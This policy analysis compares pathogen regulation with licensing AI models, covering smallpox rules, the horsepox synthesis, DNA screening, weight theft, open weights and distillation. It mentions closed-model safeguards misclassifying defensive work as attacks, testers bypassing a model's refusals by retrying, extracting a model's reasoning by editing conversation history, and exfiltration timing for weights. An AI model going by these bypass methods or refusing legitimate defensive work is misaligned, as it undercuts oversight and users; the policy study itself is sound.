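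The safest way to borrow from FSAP would be to suspend an activity instead of a whole company. An FSAP suspension can already apply to some of a laboratory's biological agents and not others. An AI authority could, for example, license cybersecurity tests that use AI agents with network access and publish the conditions for isolating those agents. It could suspend the tests for a breach without proving that a catastrophe was near, and an independent tribunal could review the decision within days. Customers would keep their service, so the authority would have less reason to hesitate. It would still need emergency orders for dangers that the licence conditions didn't cover.

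## How pathogen law treats gene sequences and synthetic genomes

When the CDC stopped work at Fort Detrick, the Army could lock up its Ebola virus. It couldn't have locked up the virus's genetic sequence, because scientists had already published it. Pathogen law has faced this problem for decades, and it treats three things differently:

- The organism is the virus, bacterium or other microbe itself.
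- The genetic material is a physical molecule of DNA or RNA. Companies can make DNA to order from a written sequence and post it to a customer.
- The sequence is text, a string of letters that describes the molecule. A poxvirus genome is about 200,000 letters long, so at two bits per letter it takes up 50 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

### What the laws cover

The US select agent programme (FSAP) covers the organisms on its list, including genetically modified versions, and some of their genetic material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* requires a laboratory to register for DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, or that cells can use to make a listed toxin. The same regulation lets the government exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if anyone restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

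The Federal Select Agent Program regulates viral genomes that can start an infection on their own. Its *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* (2017) excludes viral genomes that need further help to do so, along with the DNA of bacteria. This spares many laboratories from regulation when they handle harmless fragments, for example to run diagnostic tests. But the exemption becomes riskier as scientists get better at turning genetic material into a working virus.

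The programme doesn't cover sequences stored as text. The guidance lists "sequence information" among the things the programme doesn't regulate, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, which excludes computer files.

Canada's definition is broader. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA) defines a human pathogen as a micro-organism, nucleic acid or protein that is on an official list or falls into Risk Groups 2 to 4, which are based on the ability to cause disease in people. The Act also covers synthetic forms, and its definition of producing a pathogen includes synthesising it. Someone who built a dangerous human virus from purchased DNA would therefore need a licence even if the virus was new and unlisted. Anyone who accidentally makes a pathogen during lawful work must tell the health minister without delay.

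Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA) doesn't treat a sequence file as a pathogen. Parliament amended the Act in March 2026, and its preamble now recognises that preventing the theft of sensitive information about pathogens helps to protect the public. A preamble can guide a court's reading of the Act, but it doesn't require anyone to get a licence for data.

In the UK, Schedule 5 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* includes certain nucleic acids derived from the microbes it lists. It defines a toxin to include "any nucleic acid sequence coding for the toxin", which could in theory cover a sequence written as text. But the duties apply to a "dangerous substance", which the relevant part of the Act, *Security of Pathogens and Toxins*, defines as anything that contains or carries a listed substance. A court would probably not consider a computer file containing such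 a sequence to be a substance.

| Regime | Organism | Genetic material | Sequence as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FSAP | Listed agents | If it can produce infectious virus or a listed toxin | Not covered |
| Canada: HPTA | Risk Groups 2 to 4, listed or not | If it is listed or meets the definition of a risk group | Not covered |
| UK: Schedule 5 | Listed agents | Certain material from listed microbes, and material coding for listed toxins | Apparently not covered |

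### Special limits for smallpox

Governments are strictest about variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus. In Justice Canada's version of the Canadian Act, variola is the only human pathogen on the prohibited list, so the minister can't license anyone to work with it.

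In the United States, unauthorised production or possession of variola carries a sentence of 25 years to life. The U.S. Code defines variola as a virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major that contains more than 85% of the gene sequence of variola major or minor.

Health officials soon worried that the 85% figure might make it a crime to work with related viruses such as vaccinia, which manufacturers use to make smallpox vaccine, because these viruses might also pass 85% by at least one way of counting. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the offence because similarity between sequences wasn't enough to define an agent, but Congress kept it. The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) solved the immediate problem by reading "derivative" to mean something people had made from variola. The law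 works only because lawyers consider where a virus came from as well as the seemingly objective percentage.

The WHO separately recommends that nobody outside the two authorised laboratories hold more than 20% of the variola genome. According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the figure appeared in a proposal by WHO advisers to let other laboratories work with fragments up to that size. In 2015 a WHO advisory group considered what synthetic biology meant for smallpox, and the WHO later updated its recommendations on distributing, handling and synthesising variola DNA. The recommendations are binding only on laboratories in countries that have put them into law.

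### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016 researchers at the University of Alberta told a WHO committee that they had made horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct. Berger (2024) reports in *Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* that the work took six months and cost $100,000. The team, which hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, bought the DNA from a commercial firm and published its method in January 2018.

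The researchers seem to have followed the law. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, write that they obtained a legal review and every approval their university required, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. American rules would not have stopped the project. Horsepox wasn't a select agent, and NTI, a security non-profit, points out that US policies on dual-use research didn't apply to privately funded work or to work abroad.

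The approvals for the horsepox experiment mostly concerned laboratory safety. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, notes that horsepox doesn't infect people and argues that the greatest risk came from a paper that made it easier to create smallpox. Filters and locked doors don't reduce that risk. The university's biosafety officers had approved the experiment, but David Evans, who led it, said that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of regulating such work.

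Experts disagree about how much the paper would help a terrorist. Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce argue that the work needs advanced training and facilities that few people have, and that skilled scientists could already learn the principles from earlier papers. Some other virologists also saw no major technical advance in it. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who sat on the WHO committee, said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do.

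A regulator could have avoided settling that argument by first asking whether anyone needed to synthesise the virus. The CDC already had a natural sample and, Inglesby reports, would have been willing to share it. Seth Lederman, whose company sponsored the research, told NPR that he wouldn't have been interested in synthesis if he had known he could get a natural sample (KPBS, 2018). Evans had traced the CDC's sample in 2014. Another reason he and Noyce give for synthesis is that it provided "commercial freedom to operate". Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, found the scientific and business cases for a horsepox vaccine weak.

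Accounts also differ on what the WHO knew. Inglesby writes that nobody told its smallpox committee about the experiment until it was over, while Noyce and Evans write that they had informed the WHO of their research interests. Both could be true, since telling the WHO about a research interest is different from asking it to approve an experiment.

Noyce and Evans think attempts to hold back technology have always failed, and that governments should regulate its products, meaning the pathogens, because "that is where the risk resides". Inglesby, by contrast, wants a special review before anyone funds or starts an experiment that could increase the risk of a pandemic. The horsepox case supports Inglesby's earlier review, because a law that regulates only the finished virus can't address the risk from a published method.

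### Flagging sequences instead of predicting danger

*Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a 2010 National Research Council report, judged that reliably predicting danger from a sequence was decades away. It also offered two more modest ideas.

One option was to use sequences for classification. A computer can compare new DNA with many known examples to assess whether it belongs to a listed species, without predicting what the organism would do. The committee thought this could give laboratories and DNA companies a clearer line between regulated and unregulated material. The smallpox dispute shows why they wanted one, since a single percentage didn't clearly separate variola from its relatives.

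The committee's other idea was a "yellow flag" for sequences of concern, such as genes that contribute to disease. A match would prompt a company or laboratory to look more closely, but it wouldn't make the material illegal. This is sensible because a gene that is dangerous in one organism may do nothing in another, so banning the gene would stop a lot of harmless research.

AI has made the committee's forecast less certain. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some recent models predict how well variants of a virus will do from their sequences alone. But a prediction good enough to help a researcher choose experiments may still be much too unreliable for a law under which people can be imprisoned.

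### Screening orders and customers

Screening DNA orders is the closest existing practice to a yellow flag. A DNA synthesis company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the order looks worrying, staff ask what it is for and may refuse it. The control therefore applies when a written sequence is about to be made into a physical molecule.

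A match can't be proof of bad intent, because most matches come from legitimate scientists. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are malicious, and its software flags 95% of the malicious orders and 1% of the rest:

- Malicious orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Other orders flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one flag in 106 would be malicious, so staff need time and expertise to investigate, which gives careful companies higher costs than careless ones. That is a strong argument for making screening compulsory, since careful companies otherwise lose business.

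Noyce and Evans wrote in 2018 that company screening worked well. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, published the same year, objected that screening didn't cover most companies. Both claims could be right, because screening can work well at the companies that use it even if most don't.

The United States has mostly relied on guidance for screening orders. The health department published voluntary screening standards in 2010, which FSAP recommends even for orders outside its own rules. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, shortly before that requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use companies that screen. In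 early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require the companies themselves to screen, regardless of who funds the research.

The UK's October 2024 guidance for DNA companies and their customers is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening mandatory, including for sellers of machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before it becomes law.

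Under these rules, neither the customer nor the sequence would need a licence. But a company that made genetic material covered by FSAP would still have to follow the programme's registration and transfer rules.

### The H5N1 papers and the Dutch export licence

Screening can't stop someone from publishing a dangerous method. Governments tried two ways to prevent publication after Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people, so the results suggested that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic.

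In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details of how to repeat them. The advisers could not compel this, but the journals delayed publication. Scientists who monitored bird flu had good reason to see the details, but no system existed for giving the full papers only to them. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The following month the American advisers looked at revised versions and changed their minds, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam one. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer.

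Pathogen law probably came closest to licensing a file when the Dutch government decided that sending the Rotterdam manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would count as exporting controlled technology, and that Fouchier needed a licence under EU law. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that neither exemption applied, partly because the research had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the researchers had received their licence. It didn't decide whether they had needed one.

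Under the public information exemption, a scientist may need permission to send a paper to a journal, but once the journal has published it, anyone can send it anywhere. The control therefore applies only before publication. It also varies by country. American export rules generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so the Wisconsin team didn't face the same demand.

An export licence does have one advantage over voluntary restraint. As Inglesby points out, an author whose paper one journal rejects can try another, and only one has to accept it. If each journal independently had a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous paper, the chance that ten of them would all refuse it is:

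0.9^10 ≈ 35%

A government's refusal would apply to all foreign journals at once. But the Dutch government made its decision after the research was complete and Fouchier had described it at a conference, when refusing permission would have achieved less. It would have been better to decide before the experiment. The US government moved in that direction in March 2012 with a policy that required review of certain dual-use research, but the policy covered only federally funded research on 15 listed agents, which did not include horsepox.

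### Sorting pathogen data for AI training

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed controlling some of the data that laboratories produce, before AI developers can train on it. Their system has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name alludes to the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two systems don't correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access rule |
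|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

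Evidence that training data matters comes from models whose developers left some of it out. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses after its developers removed viral proteins from the training data. Evo 2 had the same gap in its training data as its predecessor, Evo. It made poor predictions about human viruses but improved when other researchers trained it further on the missing kind of data. Leaving data out therefore works only while people who have the model can't easily get that data elsewhere, which is the main argument for controlling the data itself.

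At levels 3 and 4, scientists would bring their code to a trusted research environment, which is a secure computer system. They could take away results that passed a check, but not the data. The system would also block them from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Medical researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

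Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would apply to private as well as federally funded research, which would close one of the gaps in US policy that the horsepox synthesis exposed, provided other countries did the same.

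The proposal covers only newly created data, because no government could recall what is already public. Its levels assume that experimental data on what a virus does will be especially important, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences alone. Some of the proposed safeguards also don't work well yet. For example, hidden marks that would identify the source of leaked data may not survive editing.

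Supporters of open science have good reasons to object to the proposal. Scientists posted the first genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, when Wuhan had reported only 41 cases, and vaccine makers started designing vaccines within days. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but the most valuable sequence may come before anyone knows that such an outbreak is under way, and a new animal or human virus would normally fall into at least level 1.

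Access rules can also be slow or unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on a request, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions with little chance of appeal. GISAID, the database where laboratories shared most of their Covid-19 genomes, requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Those conditions reassured some countries that others wouldn't exploit their data without credit. But in early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter asking colleagues to use fully open databases instead, because the restrictions slowed their work.

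Small laboratories would also struggle with the expense of secure systems that have enough computing power for AI. Under the proposal, Congress would pay to build such a system, and users would pay its running costs.

The case for controls is strongest for level 4, where the data is rare, expensive to produce and directly about making viruses more dangerous. It is weakest for level 1, which would cover ordinary viral sequences. Public databases already hold vast numbers of those, so restricting new ones would burden every virologist and withhold little from anyone who wanted to train a model.

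### Licensing a thing that can be sent as a file

Pathogen law in all three countries leaves people free to possess a dangerous sequence and regulates what they make from it. This works as long as making an organism is difficult. A criminal who downloads a viral genome still needs physical DNA, a laboratory and considerable skill, each of which gives authorities a chance to intervene. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* accepts that no policy can remove the ability to re-create such viruses, and argues for rules that make it harder to do so illegally and easier to detect anyone who does.

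That protection weakens as the technology gets cheaper. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years. At a steady rate, it would halve every:

10 × ln 2 ÷ ln 250 ≈ 1.26 years

Controls on DNA companies would have to cover more sellers and more machines over time, as the proposed EU law is meant to do.

A licence for the file itself would have to take effect before anyone makes an uncontrolled copy. The Dutch government once had the chance to refuse permission at that stage, but granted it. The data levels would routinely create that chance by keeping new data in a secure system from the start. Limiting how fast data can leave wouldn't be enough, because genome files are so small. A limit of 100 megabits per second would delay the theft of model weights by almost two days, but the theft of a 50-kilobyte genome by only 4 milliseconds.

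Model weights are easier to guard than a genome in that respect, but a thief needs only computing hardware to use them, so a regulator has fewer chances to step in after a theft.

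## Where easily copied models break the comparison

A laboratory can lock its plague bacteria in a freezer, but an AI developer's most dangerous possession is a file. This is the main objection to treating developers like pathogen laboratories. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A licence controls a dangerous thing by controlling the people who hold it.
2. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly, without anybody noticing.
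3. The copy works without the original holder's skill or premises.
4. So licensing fails once a single copy escapes.

The objection's first premise covers only possession, which is one part of what a pathogen licence controls. The US select agent programme (FSAP) controls who may hold an agent, what they do with it and in which rooms. In the Hugging Face attack, as far as anyone has reported, no weights left OpenAI, and the harm came from how the company ran its own tests. Rules on isolating AI agents would be worth having even if copies of every model were already circulating.

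Copies of model weights are exact, as the second premise states, but pathogens also multiply, and a thief can take a sample of a culture too small for anyone to notice. Most select agents also exist in nature. Plague circulates among wild rodents in the western United States, for example, and anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has therefore never controlled every source of these agents.

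Theft of model weights may be easier to notice than theft of microbes because the file is so large. Sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take about 4.4 hours, and a developer that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of catching that. But a thief who compressed each weight from two bytes to half a byte, losing some quality, would need only 1.1 hours, and an insider might carry the file out on a portable drive.

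The third premise marks a bigger difference. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, at least partly because the cult had grown a strain used in animal vaccines. An attacker who has bacteria also needs the right strain and the skill to produce and spread it, whereas much of a model's skill is built in and gets copied with it.

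Running the model does take hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model needs 25 chips just to load. In compressed form it fits on a server with eight chips, which would cost about $384 a day to rent at $2 per chip per hour. Smaller models need much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

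Large operations cost more, but not prohibitively so. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $46 at advertised prices. Running 1,200 of them, about one for each agent in the Hugging Face case, would cost about $55,000. Criminals may not have to pay this, because some break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

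But a copied model doesn't yet replace all of the user's skill. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI thinks the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

Whether one escaped copy defeats licensing, as the conclusion claims, depends on who gets it. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, but a criminal might post it online. A stolen model also gets no better unless the thief can improve it, while the developer goes on to build better ones. That helps defenders against cyberattacks, who can use the newer models. It helps less with biological weapons, because good instructions for making one still work after a better model comes out.

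### Pathogens and weights compared

| | Select agents | Unpublished weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Low for someone with a laboratory | A few hours of network time and some storage | A free download |
| Detecting theft | Hard if the thief takes a tiny sample | Possible during the transfer, hard afterwards | Nothing to steal |
| Inventory | Agents, locations and people with access | Systems and accounts that can reach the weights | Impossible |
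| Recall | Registered holders can destroy stocks, but natural sources remain | The developer and its cloud providers can delete their copies | Private copies remain |
| Skill needed | Microbiology, plus production and dispersal for an attack | Setting up servers, with the model supplying some expertise | The same, or less through a hosting service |
| Number of holders | 230 registered US entities in 2024 | A few developers and their cloud providers | Unknown |
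| Legitimate users | 8,902 people with US approval in 2024 | Millions of customers, who never need the file | Companies, researchers and the public |

The last row shows an advantage for AI licensing. A customer can use a closed model without holding its weights, whereas a scientist must have plague bacteria to culture them. An authority could therefore keep the number of holders very small while millions of people used the model, as long as the weights weren't published.

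### Theft

The best-known leak of a language model began with an authorised transfer. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues report that people had posted them on several websites within a week. Knowing who a recipient is isn't enough to trust them with the weights. For pathogens, FSAP deals with this problem by requiring the recipient to be registered and to follow the same security rules as the sender.

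Public evidence of stolen frontier weights is scarcer, although a successful spy would keep the theft secret. A licence suits this danger well because it can require security before there are weights to steal. For this reason, *Certified Safe* concludes that any regulation of frontier AI should start early in development.

Even if one theft is enough to put a model beyond control, lowering the odds is valuable. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance a year of losing their best model's weights. The chance that none of them does so in three years is:

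0.95^15 ≈ 46%

If licence conditions cut each developer's yearly risk to 1%, the chance rises to 0.99^15, or about 86%. These risks are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The most capable states might also defeat whatever security a licence required, as the RAND security levels suggest.

If a model is stolen, suspending the developer's licence doesn't affect the stolen copy. Incident reporting is more useful, because the developer still has an identical model that officials can test to find out what the thief can now do.

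### Open release

A company can't take back weights it has published, and AISI points out that users can also remove the model's safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and the length of that lag determines how long a licence on closed models could keep a capability scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It combined many tests into one score and resampled the results to allow for uncertainty. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

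That is a lenient test. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also says its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied in full to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the same analysis warns that private testers may get worse results from open models because of the hosting companies they use.

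AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but well behind the strongest American models.

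The gap hasn't kept shrinking. In October Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. A regulator shouldn't rely on a single score, because an open model can be at the frontier on one test and still be half a year behind on a broader measure.

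A licence can still control the decision to publish a model's weights. Companies have begun to make that decision more cautiously even without licensing. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, then published the weights later in August. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its main Qwen series without weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it. Tencent's precaution may not last, since others can retrain a published model, as they did with Evo 2 to make up for its missing virus data.

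Once a model's weights are public, no authority can realistically register everyone who holds them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in an investigation with the House's China committee, found that the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States is widespread but hard to track. Much of this use still goes through companies that an authority could identify. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August open models received 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Hosting services could check customers and block abuse, but a criminal could avoid these services by running the model privately.

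### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights would object to licensing even if it worked perfectly, mainly because they worry about concentration of power. A strict licence would let one government and a few companies decide who could use the most capable models and for what. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after the government's directive, its customers had no say. OpenAI has also announced that it will pull its models from the programming tool Cursor, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had built its own coding model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, which no supplier can switch off because Anysphere already has a copy.

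Open models also have practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines, keep patients' data there, and rely on the model not to change suddenly. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on them. Anderljung and colleagues accept that open models let academics examine large systems and hold their developers to account. A researcher who can only use a company's interface may lose access after publishing something the company dislikes.

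The Hugging Face attack is the best example of open models helping with defence. The company used them to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Some signatories sell chips and cloud computing, so they also stand to gain if more people run their own models.

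Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The defensive argument works much better for software than for disease, because a company can use a model to find and fix a software flaw faster than anyone can protect people against a new virus.

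Open weights don't entirely remove dependence on suppliers. Most of the open models Americans use through OpenRouter are Chinese, and the House investigators think China publishes them partly to make other countries dependent. If the developers stopped releasing weights, users would keep the versions they had downloaded but might have to pay for the next one or do without it.

This is a strong case against licensing open models in general, but it is weaker for a model that tests have shown can help someone cause mass casualties. Anderljung and colleagues suggest treating such a capability like a newly discovered software flaw, which researchers keep quiet until there is a fix. Some capabilities, however, may never have a fix.

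### Imitation

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a rival can copy much of what the model can do by training another model on its answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT this way, using LLaMA as the base. The closest equivalent in biology is rebuilding a virus from its published sequence, but training on a model's answers produces an approximation rather than an exact copy.

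NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid the companies' identities. According to Engadget, the agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, an American company, had also trained models on OpenAI's output.

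It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from imitation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, while several of the companies dispute such claims. A natural test began in October, when Anthropic strengthened its defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one defence that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese models now fall further behind, imitation was probably important. But the United States tightened access to chips the following month, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

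Controls on who holds the weights don't stop a company from imitating a model by querying it. A licence can slow imitators by requiring developers to check customers' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of use and tell other developers about them. But a company with thousands of accounts under other people's names will still get some answers. Keeping a model in-house works better because outsiders then can't query it.

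### Development abroad

A foreign company can also build a comparable model itself, and an American licence doesn't bind it. It may not even need a training run large enough to reach an American compute threshold. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about one-seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took perhaps 11 times as much computation, though Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Some of the saving may come from imitation, and the rest would come from better methods of the kind that reduce computing needs everywhere.

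China could impose its own controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and could restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. It isn't in force, but it suggests that Beijing, too, sees a reason to stop some models from spreading.

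The United States can also act through hardware. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right points. On 19 November the Commerce Department introduced licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to companies from countries it considers a security concern. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a summary of Reuters reporting, says the rules could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects that losing all access to foreign computing might lengthen the wait between its major models from six months to a year or more.

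Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that such limits, together with the defences against imitation, could widen the lag to nine months, but DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Hardware controls also slow training much more than use, so they can delay the next open model but do little about one that people have already downloaded.

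Many governments also control exports of biological equipment such as large fermenters, because licensing their own laboratories has no effect on foreign ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military sites and killed more than 60 people. This history is not generally treated as a reason to let American universities keep anthrax without supervision.

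This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a licence must stop hostile states to be worthwhile, but it works less well for published AI models. The Soviet Union didn't offer its anthrax to criminals worldwide, whereas a foreign company that publishes a dangerous model comes much closer to doing so. The United States then faces the danger at home, however well it has licensed its own developers.

### How much a delay is worth

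If other developers will eventually publish a similar model, a licence mainly buys time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, and the authority delays its release until 1 April while software companies use it to find and fix flaws. With a lag of four months, the result depends on how rivals catch up:

- If they need the released model's answers, an equally capable open model arrives around 1 August, and the defenders have had seven months.
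- If they would have got there anyway, it arrives around 1 May, and the defenders have had four.

In the second case the authority has ensured that defenders were the first to use the closed model, but it hasn't delayed the open one. That head start is still useful, though each extra month of delay keeps the closed model from ordinary customers and brings the foreign one closer to being the best available. A delay longer than the lag would achieve little unless other countries agreed to wait as well.

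The time also helps only if people use it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw early doesn't protect people until the fix is installed on their computers, and hospitals and small firms often install fixes late.

In four months, governments could warn DNA companies about particular sequences or strengthen screening, but developing, testing and producing a new vaccine normally takes much longer. A licence that only delays release therefore protects better against cyberattacks than against pandemics. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the authority would have to keep the weights from spreading for years, and would need the governments of other leading AI countries to do the same.
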